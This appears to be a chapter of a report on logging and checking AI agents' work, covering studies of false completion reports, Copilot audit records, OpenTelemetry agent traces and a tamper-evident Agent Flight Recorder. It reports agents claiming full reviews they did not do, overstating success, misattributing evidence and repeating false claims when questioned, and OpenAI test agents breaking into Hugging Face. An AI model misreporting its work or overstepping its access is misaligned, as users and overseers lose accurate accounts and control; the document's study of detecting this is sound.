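Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, then compared the agent's final message and any saved report with the list of unread files. It only had to judge whether the message was honest about what the agent had done, not work out what the agent had done, so its job was much easier than that of Advani's judges. In 80% of the incomplete runs, or 55% of all runs, the agent either claimed a full review or didn't mention the unread files.

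| Model | Runs that read every file | Incomplete runs that claimed a full review | Incomplete runs that did not mention the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 64% | 19% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 59% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 74% | 2% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 10% | 66% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22% | 56% | 40% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 18% | 34% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41% | 58% | 37% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 55% | 30% |
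| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 52% | 13% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40% | 58% | 8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33% | 63% | 22% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43% | 74% | 9% |

Each model had 100 runs except Gemini, which had 40 because it refused the three code tasks. Grok seldom made an explicit false claim but usually didn't mention the gap, so a checker that looked only for false sentences would have rated it far too highly.

The researchers had planted defects in the material. Agents that skipped files but claimed a full review missed 58% of the defects, compared with 32% for agents that had read something from every file. Agents that admitted to a partial review missed 77%, but their users knew that the review was incomplete.

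In another 1,200 runs with six of the models, the researchers either required or prohibited subagents, helper agents that do part of the work. Agents with subagents completed more reviews. But when a review was still incomplete, the report was misleading in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the model.

Smyth and colleagues suspect that training rewards a convincing report as well as finished work, though they did not test this. OpenAI has trained models to admit when they cannot do a task. The three GPT-5.6 models came out after OpenAI introduced this training, but their reports were still misleading in 94% of incomplete runs.

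These rates would probably be lower for ordinary tasks. The researchers chose large sets of files because smaller ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, and they refined the tasks mainly on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against it. However, the test could also miss false claims, because an agent that saw only one line of each file could claim to have read them all in full without being counted as dishonest. This kind of overclaiming is easy to correct because the harness already has the tool calls and can add to the closing message a list of the files the agent opened.

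### False claims in real coding work

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) studied real conversations between software developers and their agents. They used SWE-chat, a collection of sessions that developers chose to log in public repositories. The researchers drew 500 sessions at random and found 435 usable work reports. One researcher compared each report with the conversation and tool records before it, and another verified the result. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37%) and three or more in 57.

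"Unfaithful" here covers claims that went beyond the evidence as well as those it contradicted, so some may have been true. The researchers did not count claims they could not resolve, which would lower the figure. The developers in SWE-chat are early adopters working on public code, and agents in private companies may do better or worse.

To find out what kinds of false claims agents make, the researchers used a separate set of cases in which a user had challenged the agent's report and the agent had admitted the error. They classified 339 claims, a few of which fit two categories.

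| Kind of claim | Number | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 235 | Part of the work is missing, fails under some conditions, or has passed only a preliminary test | A plugin passed a test with a simulated client, but hung when the user started it |
| Misreported observation | 45 | A number, an action or the result of a check is wrong | The agent counted 14 pending tasks when there were 10 |
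| Faulty explanation | 42 | A guess becomes an established cause, or a technical rule is wrong | The agent blamed one audio component for silence without isolating it |
| Misattributed evidence | 28 | A real result belongs to another source, object or version | The agent called a new release "deployed and healthy" because an older version had passed its health check |

Because these cases depend on a user noticing the error, the table probably understates kinds that are hard to notice. Most involved some real work, which makes them harder to catch than pure invention. In one of them, an agent had to update a pull request, a proposed set of code changes awaiting approval:

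1. The agent merged the changes, and 225 tests passed.
2. It pushed (uploaded) the result to a new branch in the project's main repository.
3. It reported "Done".
4. The user saw that the pull request still had conflicts. It took its code from a branch in the contributor's own copy of the repository, which the agent had not touched.
5. The agent tried again under the branch name it expected, and the pull request still did not change.
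6. It finally noticed that it had the wrong repository, pushed to the contributor's copy, and confirmed that the pull request contained the new code without conflicts.

The tests and the first push did happen, and a log of tool calls would have recorded both as successes, but neither was evidence about the pull request. If the harness had looked up the pull request's latest version before step 3 and compared it with the version the agent had just made, it would have found the mismatch.

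Resolving a false report took an average of 4.3 more user messages and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time (median 5.6 minutes). These times include waiting, so they do not measure the developer's labour.

### A completed entry and a missing file

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSWE*, asked coding agents to build new agents and to change existing ones, then tested the resulting agents on cases the builders had not seen. In 13 of the 33 runs where a builder delivered a modified agent, that agent reported an outcome that its own effect log or stored data contradicted. A run counted if this happened in at least one of six test cases, so the rate per message may be much lower. The study found a case in which the log used to check the agent's message was also misleading.

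In one test, a modified version of the coding agent OpenHands had to keep the local and remote copies of a workspace in sync. It reported that it had applied a change exactly once, but the test environment had recorded no local change, and a file in the remote copy was missing from the local one. The researchers concluded that a completed entry in the effect log does not show that the two copies match.

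The reliability of an effect log depends on where its entries come from. If the agent's software writes "completed" at the end of a procedure, the entry is another self-report, even if it looks like a database record. An entry for the refund should therefore record what the refunds table contained afterwards and name the copy of the database that the harness read.

Wang and colleagues also audited 61 final reports that the builders wrote about their own work. AI tools suggested some of the labels and the researchers reviewed them. The records contradicted nine reports that claimed completion, but none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. The numbers are small, but an organisation with limited time should probably check claims of success first.

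### Tools and claims of completion

An agent's report of its progress can also change when its actual progress has not. Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, gave models scripted tasks with several steps, such as moving a meeting and then notifying the participants. After the first step, the model had to report its progress, and the correct answer was that work remained. In one version, they withdrew the tool for the next step and added a field assigning that step to another system. False reports of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4% of responses across nine models, although the same work remained.

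Some of those reports may have been misunderstandings, since a model could take "completed" to mean that it had nothing left to do, not that the user's task was finished. A follow-up with eight models tested the two changes separately, and each increased false reports of completion. Withdrawing the tool also increased correct reports, because the models reported their progress more often.

In the refund example, if the email service fails and the harness withdraws the email tool, the agent may report the case as completed even though nobody has written to the customer. The log should record which tools the agent had at the time and distinguish "the agent has finished its part" from "the customer's request is complete".

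Asking the agent to confirm its report is a poor check. When models wrongly reported that they had finished, the researchers asked them directly about their progress, and all 820 answers repeated the error.

Agents can also understate their progress. In a customer-service simulation, GPT-6 Astra identified the stage of a task correctly every time while work was under way, but only 48% of the time once the work was finished. Part of the gap may come from tasks that end by transferring the customer to a person, since it is debatable whether those count as completed. An agent that treats a completed refund as pending may issue it again, so a log must also make it possible to correct reports that understate progress.

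### Storing the report beside the evidence

A log should include the agent's report, labeled as a self-report, along with the receipt from the receiving system and a fresh reading of that system. Inaccurate reports should stay in the log because they record what the agent told the user, and someone may have relied on them.

A harness's record that an action succeeded can disagree with a later check of the result. In openJiuwen, a harness for agents that operate a computer's screen and keyboard, a success mark means only that the harness carried out the action as asked. *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (2026) describes a further step in which the harness reads the saved file back from disk. *VeriCUA* (2026), a method for checking such agents, distinguishes between the record of what the agent saw and did, a new look at the screen, and the stored data. It labels each finding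 with its source, so a reader can tell an old screenshot from a current reading.

Whoever checks an agent's work should not rely on the agent's account of it. *StateAct* (2026) describes a separate checker that starts when an agent declares its work finished. The checker receives the original instruction and access to the machine, but not the agent's messages or plan, so a confident summary cannot affect its result. It has to find the file or database the user asked the agent to change, and it rejects evidence from extra files the agent created.

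A reading should also cover details such as the amount. A check that only looks for a refund row for order 7743 would pass a refund of 4 dollars, even if that was the wrong amount. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, recommend checking every expected value and allowing the results true, false and unknown. Unknown is necessary because some systems take time to show a change, so an early query may return old data.

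For the refund, the harness can split the chat reply into its claims. The details are invented.

| Self-report | Receipt | Fresh reading | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I have refunded $40" | Transaction 90412 | Refunds table at 14:02:07: one row, order 7743, $40 | True in the shop's database |
| "to your card ending 9010. The money is on its way." | None yet | Card company not yet queried | Unknown |

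A more careful reply would have told the customer that the shop had approved the refund and would send it to the card.

### Which effects to check

Nobody can check everything. Each type of action needs its own check, because software can't infer from a request alone what the result should look like. Every check adds a query and a delay. Some effects can't be checked. For example, the shop can't look inside a customer's mailbox, and another company may offer no way to query its records. Even when a check succeeds, its result may be out of date a second later.

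Despite these drawbacks, checking does prevent errors. Mansoor and colleagues tested one small model, Gemini Flash-Lite, with simulated unreliable tools. It had to activate a customer's account and send one welcome message. When faults were frequent, an agent that simply retried after an error caused duplicate effects in 72% of runs. When the harness checked the target first and attached an idempotency key, the rate fell to 20%. This is weak evidence for how much checking helps, because the test combined both measures and the researchers had told the retrying agent not to check.

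Wang (2026), in *Callability Is Not Operability*, found that checking the resulting state reduced incorrect closing claims by 27.8 percentage points across three model families, though the families differed widely. Wang argues that even a more capable model needs such checks because it cannot work out what a lost reply contained.

Checking selectively is the better way to reduce this overhead. Wang sorts operations into those that only read data, those that can be reversed, those that a second action can compensate for, and those that are irreversible. The shop can skip a state check when the agent only looks up an order. An internal note on the customer's file is easy to correct, so an occasional check is enough. Every refund is worth checking, because getting money back from a customer is slow and may fail. Every email is worth checking too, because the shop cannot recall it, although the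 check can only cover the mail servers' replies and any bounces.

The shop should assign these categories in advance, by operation and target. Letting the agent choose would be unsafe, since the PocketOS agent wrongly guessed that its deletion would affect only a rehearsal system. A check after an irreversible act can stop a repeat and show staff whom to contact, but it can't prevent the act itself, so the shop needs to verify the duplicate charge before the agent sends the money.

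Yang and colleagues recommend checking agents' reports routinely, and most thoroughly when a developer relies on them to decide what to accept or release. A wrong count of pending tasks may do little harm in a progress update, but more if a manager uses it to decide that a product is ready.

For everything else, automatic screening can pick out reports for a person to examine. Yang and colleagues built a detector on GPT-6 Astra that compares each claim with the agent's records. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims their annotators had marked, and 91% of its alarms were correct. The same model found 60% when given only a one-sentence request. The detector did much better than Advani's judges did on a different test, but it still missed about one unfaithful claim in eight, and it can only use evidence that the records contain. The shop should therefore also check a random sample of low-risk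 actions against the target system to find errors that neither the agent nor the detector noticed. For the remaining actions, it should enter "not checked" in the log so that nobody later mistakes an empty field for a confirmation.

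## Two logging formats in use: Microsoft's Copilot audit record and OpenTelemetry

Checking an agent's report requires records that the agent didn't write, and many companies already have some. Microsoft logs the use of Copilot, its AI assistant for Word, Outlook, Teams and other programs, for any organisation that has auditing turned on. The log shows who used Copilot and which files it opened. Developers who build their own agents can use OpenTelemetry, an open standard for traces, which show the steps a program took and how long each one lasted. By default, neither format contains the text of a reply or has a field for confirmed delivery.

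### A sample Copilot record

Microsoft's *Copilot interaction events overview* includes two sample records dated December 2023. In the fuller one, a user chats with Copilot through Bing, and Copilot reads a Word document to answer. These are its main fields:

| Field | Value in the sample | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| `CreationTime` | 14 December 2023, 02:11:55 | When the exchange took place, with no time zone |
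| `Operation` | `CopilotInteraction` | A person used one of Microsoft's own Copilots |
| `UserId` | An administrator's account | Who used it |
| `ClientIP`, `ClientRegion` | A network address; `IN` | Where the user was (India) |
| `AppHost` | `Bing` | Which application hosted the exchange |
| `Contexts` | Empty | What the user had open |
| `AISystemPlugin` | `BingWebSearch` | Copilot searched the web |
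| `AccessedResources` | `Read`, `Document1.docx`, with its address and confidentiality label | What Copilot opened, and what it did there |
| `ModelTransparencyDetails` | `DEEP_LEO` | Which model answered |
| `Messages` | Two identifiers, one flagged as the prompt | Which messages made up the exchange |
| `ThreadId` | A long identifier | Which conversation they belong to |

`AppHost` is the closest thing to a delivery channel field in this format. Microsoft distinguishes `OutlookSidepane`, where the user chats with Copilot in a panel beside their email, from `OutlookOnCanvas`, where Copilot writes directly into the draft. `WordOnCanvas` is the equivalent for Word documents. Text in a side pane stays there unless the user copies it, but text on the canvas is already part of something the user may send. The record doesn't show whether the user kept, changed or sent the text, so an investigator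 would have to find the sent email and compare it with what Copilot wrote, as with the drafts that clinicians edit.

`Contexts` and `AccessedResources` are easy to confuse. In Microsoft's other sample, the user has `AboutElephants.docx` open in Word. That document appears in `Contexts`, but `AccessedResources` is empty, so a search of `AccessedResources` alone would miss the document the exchange was probably about.

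Each entry under `AccessedResources` has an action, such as read, create or modify. Microsoft's documentation also describes a status (success or failure), details of any policy that blocked access, and a flag for files containing instructions planted to manipulate the AI. An entry that reads "modify, success" is some evidence that Copilot changed the file, but it doesn't include the file's old or new contents. A flaw that Microsoft fixed in August 2025 had left some of Copilot's file access unlogged, so the lack of an entry from before then doesn't prove that Copilot didn't access a file.

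The format has fields for a custom agent's identifier, name and version, and for the model's name, version and publisher. Neither sample identifies an agent. The Bing sample includes a model name without a version, and the Word sample has no information about the model.

`Messages` contains identifiers and flags, including one for attempts to get around Copilot's safety rules, but not the text of the messages. It has a field for message size, but Microsoft doesn't currently use it, so the record can't show how long Copilot's reply was. The identifiers in Microsoft's samples look like timestamps in milliseconds. If they are, they date from 8 May 2024, almost five months after the records that contain them. Microsoft probably put the samples together from different sources, so they are a better guide to the format than to how complete a real record is.

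### Where Microsoft keeps the text

In *Collecting Microsoft 365 Copilot Data with Microsoft Purview eDiscovery*, a Microsoft employee posting as davidrobbins (2026) confirms that the audit log omits the text of prompts and responses. Microsoft says elsewhere that the log captures both, but then describes only the circumstances of an exchange and the files involved. That description matches the samples.

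The text goes into a hidden folder in the mailbox of the person who used Copilot. Microsoft says neither users nor administrators are meant to open this folder directly. Compliance administrators search it with eDiscovery, a set of tools for finding and exporting evidence. Staff in a special role group can also read prompts and responses in Microsoft's monitoring software. An analyst with access only to the audit log can therefore see that a colleague used Copilot on a confidential file but cannot read the conversation.

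The stored responses include links and references as well as text, so such a copy would have preserved the link in Moffatt's chat with Air Canada. An organisation can also choose to retain the exact version of a Microsoft 365 file that a response cited. A keyword search returns only the messages that contain the keyword, so it might find a reply saying "refunded" but not the question before it. An optional setting adds the rest of the exchange from the 12 hours before and after each match.

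How long the text lasts depends on the organisation's retention policy. If a user deletes a chat on day 10 under a policy that keeps messages for 30 days and then deletes them, compliance staff can still find it until the 30 days are up and for a few days afterwards. Even a policy of deleting messages after one day can take 16 days to remove them permanently. A legal hold suspends deletion. Messages under a retention policy remain searchable after an employee leaves.

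The audit record and the message text have separate retention periods. For AI applications made by other companies, Microsoft keeps the record for 180 days. If an organisation kept the text from such an application for only 30 days, the message identifiers in the record would refer to deleted text for the remaining 150 days. An organisation that expects to need the text in a dispute should set both periods together.

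### Spans for the agent and its tools

An OpenTelemetry trace consists of spans. A span is a record of one operation, with a name, a start time, an end time, a status and a set of named values called attributes. Each span also identifies its parent span, so a viewer can display a run as a tree. The code that creates spans is called instrumentation.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines an operation called `invoke_agent`, which covers a run of the agent. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines `chat` for a call to the model and `execute_tool` for a tool call. The refund could produce this trace, with invented details:

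```
invoke_agent refund-agent        14:02:01.000 - 14:02:08.000
  chat example-model             14:02:01.100 - 14:02:02.000
  execute_tool look_up_order     14:02:02.050 - 14:02:02.100
  chat example-model             14:02:02.150 - 14:02:03.050
  execute_tool add_refund        14:02:03.080 - 14:02:06.650
  chat example-model             14:02:07.050 - 14:02:07.950
```

The `invoke_agent` span can hold the agent's name, identifier and version, and the conversation's identifier. An `execute_tool` span holds the tool's name, the call's identifier and, if the call failed, the error type. The instrumentation records the tool's arguments and result only if a developer opts in. By default, the trace shows that the agent called `add_refund`, but not the refund amount or which order it was for.

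`gen_ai.output.messages`, the attribute for the model's replies, is opt-in too. It holds the model's text from before any filtering, so it may include a card number that never appeared on the customer's screen. Instrumentation may also shorten long messages, which could remove an important condition from a reply. OpenTelemetry's section on recording streamed replies piece by piece contains only "TODO".

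The `add_refund` span above lasted more than three and a half seconds because it includes the timeout and the retry from the earlier database example. Holloran (2026), in *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry*, says the span for a model call should cover any automatic retries. If a developer applies the same rule to a refund, two attempts appear in the log as one slow, successful operation. Without an idempotency key, the customer would have received 80 dollars, and the span would have looked the same.

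Giving each attempt its own span underneath would reveal the retry, but could still mislead, because the first attempt would get the error type `timeout` and the status "error" although the database had committed the refund. A span's status can only be "ok", "error" or unset, so the shop would have to add its own attribute to record an unknown outcome.

### A standard still in development

OpenTelemetry moved its definitions for generative AI into a separate repository in June 2026, when it released version 1.42.0 of its main conventions. Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that the new repository had no official release as of 21 August. According to Holloran, OpenTelemetry still marked everything in the repository as "Development" on 4 December, a status that allows attribute names to change.

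The conventions have changed before. According to the database company Greptime (2026), version 1.37 replaced separate entries for each message with three combined attributes and renamed `gen_ai.system` to `gen_ai.provider.name`. To avoid breaking existing systems, OpenTelemetry says older instrumentation should keep using the old names unless a developer opts in to the new ones. Two of the shop's programs could therefore describe the same kind of event differently, and an auditor who searched for only one name would miss the other program's entries. The shop should record which version of the conventions each program uses.

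Companies are using the conventions anyway. Anthropic, for example, added OpenTelemetry trace export to its Claude Platform as a public beta in October 2026, according to Smith's *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* (2026). But a trace covers only what the instrumented software can observe. Wang points out that a gateway, a service that passes a company's requests on to model providers, can record the model calls that go through it but not a tool that the harness runs by itself. If the shop collected traces only at a gateway, the traces would show the model's request for a refund but not the refund itself.

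OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* lists the 50 attributes that moved to the new repository. None records a recipient, a delivery channel, confirmed delivery, or the person or rule that authorised an act. Wang's August summary of the new repository mentions added operations for planning and memory, but does not mention delivery. In these spans, `server.address` is the address of the model's server, though a reader could mistake it for the address of the output's recipient.

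A developer can work around some of this. If the agent calls an email tool directly, the tool's arguments will usually include the recipient's address, which the developer can choose to record. The developer can also define custom attributes for recipients and receipts, but outsiders won't know what they mean without documentation, which was one of the problems with OpenAI's conversation logs.

### Why the text is left out by default

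OpenTelemetry's main reasons for leaving text out are that prompts and replies are sensitive and often large. Storing them can be expensive and can conflict with regulations. A company may also want one group of people to have access to performance data and another to customers' messages. OpenTelemetry's Python code therefore sets "Do not capture content" as the default. Holloran adds that the text can exceed the size limits of tracing systems, and that an outside tracing vendor probably controls access less strictly than the company does for its own database.

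Microsoft does not appear to have published its reason for keeping text out of the audit log, but leaving it out lets a security team monitor how people use Copilot without reading what they write.

These reasons make sense for a debugging tool. An engineer investigating slow replies doesn't need to read a customer's complaint, and the privacy objections to storing ChatGPT conversations also apply to traces. But a company can easily mistake its traces for a record of what its agent told people. It may discover that the content is missing only when a customer complains, and turning on content capture then won't recover the earlier conversations.

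OpenTelemetry recommends that live systems handling sensitive text or large amounts of text store it elsewhere and put a reference on the span. It considers putting the text on the span itself more suitable for uses such as testing. In the refund example, the harness could save the chat reply in a restricted database under the label `reply-5521-3` and record only that label in the trace. Engineers could then study the run's timing, while an investigator with permission could open the reply. A hash next to the label would show whether anyone had changed the stored text.

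This is the best arrangement for most agents that deal with customers, but it has weaknesses. The text and the trace can expire at different times, as they can in Microsoft's format. OpenTelemetry also has no agreed way to write the references yet, though its documentation lists this as work to do. Until it has one, an outside auditor will need the shop's help to follow the references.

### Sampling

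A busy service can produce more traces than its owner wants to pay for, so many companies keep only a sample. The tracing system usually decides at the start of a run whether to keep all of its spans or none. OpenTelemetry recommends setting certain attributes, such as the operation, the provider and the requested model, when a span begins so that the sampler can use them. The sampler can't predict from these attributes that a refund will go wrong.

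If the shop keeps a random 10% of its runs, the chance that it has no trace of a given disputed refund is 90%. If three customers complain, the chance that it has no trace of any of their refunds is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. The sample would still be good for estimating how long refunds take, because any run can substitute for another in an average. But finding out what happened to a particular customer's 40 dollars requires the trace of that customer's own run.

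Some systems wait until a run has finished and then keep every run with an error. This is an improvement, but it misses errors that the trace doesn't show. A refund that the shop paid twice may appear as a single success, and an agent that falsely claims to have finished its work doesn't trigger an error code. Bounces can also arrive too late. In the kettle example, the sampler would probably have dropped the run as normal before the first bounce arrived.

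The shop should therefore exempt from sampling every run that changes data or sends a message, or write its delivery log separately and sample only the traces. OpenTelemetry also lets a developer supply a function, called a hook, that saves prompts and replies to external storage. Instrumentation that supports hooks should call it even for runs that the sampler drops. This keeps the text, but the reference to it is lost with the span. The hook should therefore save the session, the run and the time along with the text, or nobody will be able to tell which refund a reply was about.

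### The refund in both formats

The refund example has to change to fit Microsoft's format, because Microsoft stores the text in the user's own mailbox and a customer wouldn't have a mailbox at the shop. In this version, the shop built its agent with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for making custom agents, and an employee uses it in Teams on the customer's behalf. In the table comparing the two formats, "if switched on" refers to OpenTelemetry's opt-in attributes.

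| Part of the record | Microsoft's audit record | OpenTelemetry's agent conventions |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and version | Captured | Captured, if the developer supplies them |
| Model | Captured, though the samples are incomplete | Captured |
| Person using the agent | Captured: the employee's account | Absent |
| Rule allowing refunds up to $50 | Absent | Absent |
| Text of the chat reply | By reference: an identifier for a message in the mailbox | Absent by default; captured or by reference if switched on |
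| Where the reply appeared | Captured: `AppHost` is `Teams` | Absent |
| Times | Captured: one for the exchange | Captured: start and end of each step |
| Amount and order number | Absent, unless the chat text in the mailbox mentions them | Absent by default; in the tool's arguments if switched on |
| Transaction 90412 | Absent | Absent by default; in the tool's result if switched on and the tool returns it |
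| Refund row read back from the database | Absent | Absent, unless the shop adds a span for the check |
| Email's recipient and text | Absent | Absent |
| Mail server's reply and any bounce | Absent | Absent |

The table marks the refund itself as absent from Microsoft's record because Microsoft's examples of resources are files, emails, chats and similar items, not rows in a customer's own database.

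The email is missing from the OpenTelemetry column even with every option switched on, because the outbox's relay, not the agent, sends it. To include the email in the trace, the shop would have to instrument the relay and store the trace ID with the message in the outbox. The relay could then record the recipient, the Message-ID and the service's reply in its own span. A bounce that arrived three days later would still be missing from the trace.

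## Logs that reveal tampering: the Agent Flight Recorder

A trace can include every recipient and receipt and still be weak evidence, because the people who run the system can usually edit it, and sometimes the agent can too. If a customer denies getting the 40-dollar refund and the shop produces a log entry for it, the customer can answer that somebody may have typed the entry that morning. An honest shop has the same problem, since it can't prove that it didn't change the log. *SCITT AI Agent Execution* (Emirdag, 2026), which proposes storing agents' records with an independent party, notes that operators can change the logs they control and that no third party vouches for those logs.

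Surapani and colleagues argue that people should be able to trace an agent's action to a person, limit it to what that person delegated, and contest it afterwards. They found few documented systems that reliably allow all three. Contesting an action is hard when one side holds the only record of it. The Agent Flight Recorder, which Bindschaedler and colleagues published in September 2026, lets outsiders check whether anyone has changed the record.

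### Records of the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI later let three outside researchers examine the agents' records at its offices for six days. Two worked for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one for Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' runs and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents sent each other.

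The researchers depended on OpenAI for all of this. OpenAI chose the dates they could investigate and had the right to redact non-public information from their report, though METR says the report notes any important redaction. The researchers could request data but not retrieve it from OpenAI's systems themselves. Most transcripts were missing small parts, and none gave a time for each action, so the researchers had to reconstruct the times. About 7% of the transcripts contained some false entries. There was also far too much text for three people to read, so they left much of it to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models known to have taken part in the attack.

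According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company's monitoring flagged the intrusion, and it analysed more than 17,000 logged events before it knew which model was behind them. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes a later and more detailed account, in which Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' logs from an outside server, reconstructed about 17,600 actions from them, and compared these with its own platform's logs.

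OpenAI found out later than Hugging Face. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer worried about its own data, and found evidence three days later that its agents were responsible. In Willison's (2026) account, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI realised this when it asked for its credentials to be revoked and learned that they already had been. Either way, the first usable evidence came from Hugging Face, whose logs OpenAI did not control. Hugging Face could have edited its own logs, so matching records from both companies are better evidence than either set alone.

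### Eight fields for each action

The Flight Recorder sits between an agent and its tools and writes one entry for each action. Every entry has eight fields, shown here with invented details for the refund.

| Field | What it holds | Entry for the refund |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The tool and arguments the model proposed | `add_refund`, order 7743, $40 |
| Policy evaluation | The rules that checked the proposal, their version and their verdicts | Refund limit, version 3: allowed |
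| Human approval | Who approved it, when, and the prompt they saw | None; below the $50 limit |
| Execution | The exact command sent | Add refund, order 7743, $40, key refund-88213 |
| Effects | The response, the error or the change in the data | Transaction 90412, 1 row added |
| Context provenance | Hashes of what the agent had read, and the environment | Order record, refund policy; production |
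| Code provenance | Hashes of the agent's software and tools | Refund agent and refund tool |
| Delegation provenance | The agent that passed on the task, and the authority it gave | None; the request came from the customer |

Recording execution and effects in separate fields prevents a reader from mistaking a command for its result. When the first refund attempt timed out, the execution field would have held the complete command and the effects field only a timeout. But the effects field can hold anything from a program's return value to a full comparison of the data before and after, so the shop should require that it include a fresh reading of the refunds table.

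Bindschaedler and colleagues want the approval field to carry a cryptographic signature that ties the approver to one specific action. A typed name would be easy to copy from an earlier approval. Delayed results are harder to include because the prototype records only tool calls. The shop would have to add email bounces to the log from another source.

### A chain of three entries

The recorder converts each event into bytes in a fixed order and format, so that identical content always gives the same hash. Each entry then includes the hash of the entry before it. Three entries from the refund could look like this, with invented hashes cut to four characters (real ones have 64):

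```
entry 1   previous: none   look up order 7743        hash: a41c
entry 2   previous: a41c   refund $40, order 7743    hash: 7be2
entry 3   previous: 7be2   close complaint           hash: c093
```

Suppose that somebody at the shop later changes the refund to 45 dollars. Anyone who recomputes the hashes gets this:

```
entry 1   previous: none   look up order 7743        hash: a41c
entry 2   previous: a41c   refund $45, order 7743    hash: 19d4
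entry 3   previous: 7be2   close complaint           hash: c093
```

Entry 3 still contains 7be2, but entry 2 now has the hash 19d4, so the check fails. The check can't recover the original amount.

A more careful forger would also copy 19d4 into entry 3. That would change entry 3's own hash, say to e5a7, and all three entries would agree again. The final hash would now be e5a7 instead of c093, but this would expose the edit only if somebody else had kept c093. A longer chain adds little protection, because a computer can recalculate thousands of hashes in a moment. Zorz (2026), in *Halo-record*, makes the same point about a simpler open-source recorder for agents. An operator can delete an embarrassing day's entries and reseal the chain, and the file will still pass its own check.

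### Merkle trees and epoch roots

The recorder groups entries into batches called epochs, usually of 100 in the tests. It hashes the entries in a batch, hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash remains. This structure is a Merkle tree, and the last hash is its root. For a batch of four entries with hashes h1 to h4:

```
a = H(h1 || h2)
b = H(h3 || h4)
M = H(a || b)
```

H is the hash function, and || joins two values end to end. To prove that entry 2 belongs to the batch, the shop gives an auditor entry 2, h1 and b. The auditor hashes entry 2 to get h2, combines it with h1 to get a, combines that with b to get M, and compares the result with the root. The other three entries stay private. In a batch of 100, the auditor needs only seven extra hashes. With the chain alone, the auditor would have to go through every later entry up to a hash they trusted.

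The recorder also links the batches:

R_t = H(M_t || R_{t-1})

M_t is the Merkle root of batch t, and R_{t-1} is the epoch root of the batch before it. The first batch has no predecessor, so 32 zero bytes take the place of R_{t-1}. Each epoch root therefore depends on everything the recorder has written so far. If somebody edits an entry in batch 5, M_5, R_5 and every later epoch root change. If somebody removes batch 5, an auditor can't reproduce R_6, because it was computed from R_5.

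### Publishing the root

These hashes still protect nothing if the shop holds all of them, so the recorder also sends each epoch root to a public blockchain, a step called anchoring. A blockchain is a ledger that many independent computers copy and no single company can rewrite. The anchor contains the 32-byte root, a hash of the previous root, the batch number, the sender's account and the time, but nothing from the entries. If the shop later produced the 45-dollar version of the refund, the root calculated from it would not match the published one.

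Anchoring also exposes forks, in which the operator keeps two histories that each pass every internal check and shows one to the customer and the other to its accountant. At most one history can match the published root. If the operator publishes two roots for the same batch, the earlier one counts and the later one is evidence of misconduct.

The shop must announce its blockchain account beforehand so that an auditor knows which one belongs to it. The shop could also delay an anchor until it knew whether anything embarrassing had happened, and only someone watching for regular anchors would notice. The bigger weakness is that the only evidence on the blockchain is the root. If the shop loses the entry or refuses to hand it over, the customer has a meaningless string of characters. Bindschaedler and colleagues present anchoring as a way for two organisations to settle a dispute without having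 agreed on a trusted third party. But they acknowledge that the organisations still need an arrangement for storing and disclosing the entries. Such an arrangement probably requires about as much agreement as choosing a trusted third party would.

### Disclosing one entry

The hashes cover short records that contain a fingerprint of each event's full content. The recorder encrypts the content with a different key for every event and stores it elsewhere. It derives a key for each batch from one master secret, then derives each event's key from the batch key and the event's identifier. An auditor who needs three entries out of a thousand gets three keys and can't calculate any others from them.

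This would have suited Moffatt's dispute with Air Canada, where the tribunal needed one conversation. It offers less protection against a court that wants everything, as in the ChatGPT case. Anyone who obtains a batch key can read the whole batch, and the researchers say their scheme works for cooperative audits, not compelled disclosure.

Deleting a customer's data is awkward for the same reason. If the shop destroys only the key for that customer's event, it can derive the key again from the batch key. Destroying the batch key would make the other 99 events unreadable unless the shop had first saved their keys or encrypted them again. Even then, the shop could recreate the batch key from the master secret, so it would have to deal with that secret too. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave open whether erasing data this way would satisfy European privacy law.

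### What the tests measured

The researchers generated an artificial log of 10,000 events and tampered with it at ten positions, including the last two. They added the layers of protection one at a time and tested the combination after each addition.

| Tampering | Ordinary log | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle trees | With anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an entry | 0 of 10 caught | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
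| Deleting an entry | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Reordering entries | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Forking the log | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The chain missed edits and deletions only at the final entry, which has no later entry to check it against. The Merkle tree detected those changes because the recorder had already included the final entry's hash in the batch's root. There were no false alarms.

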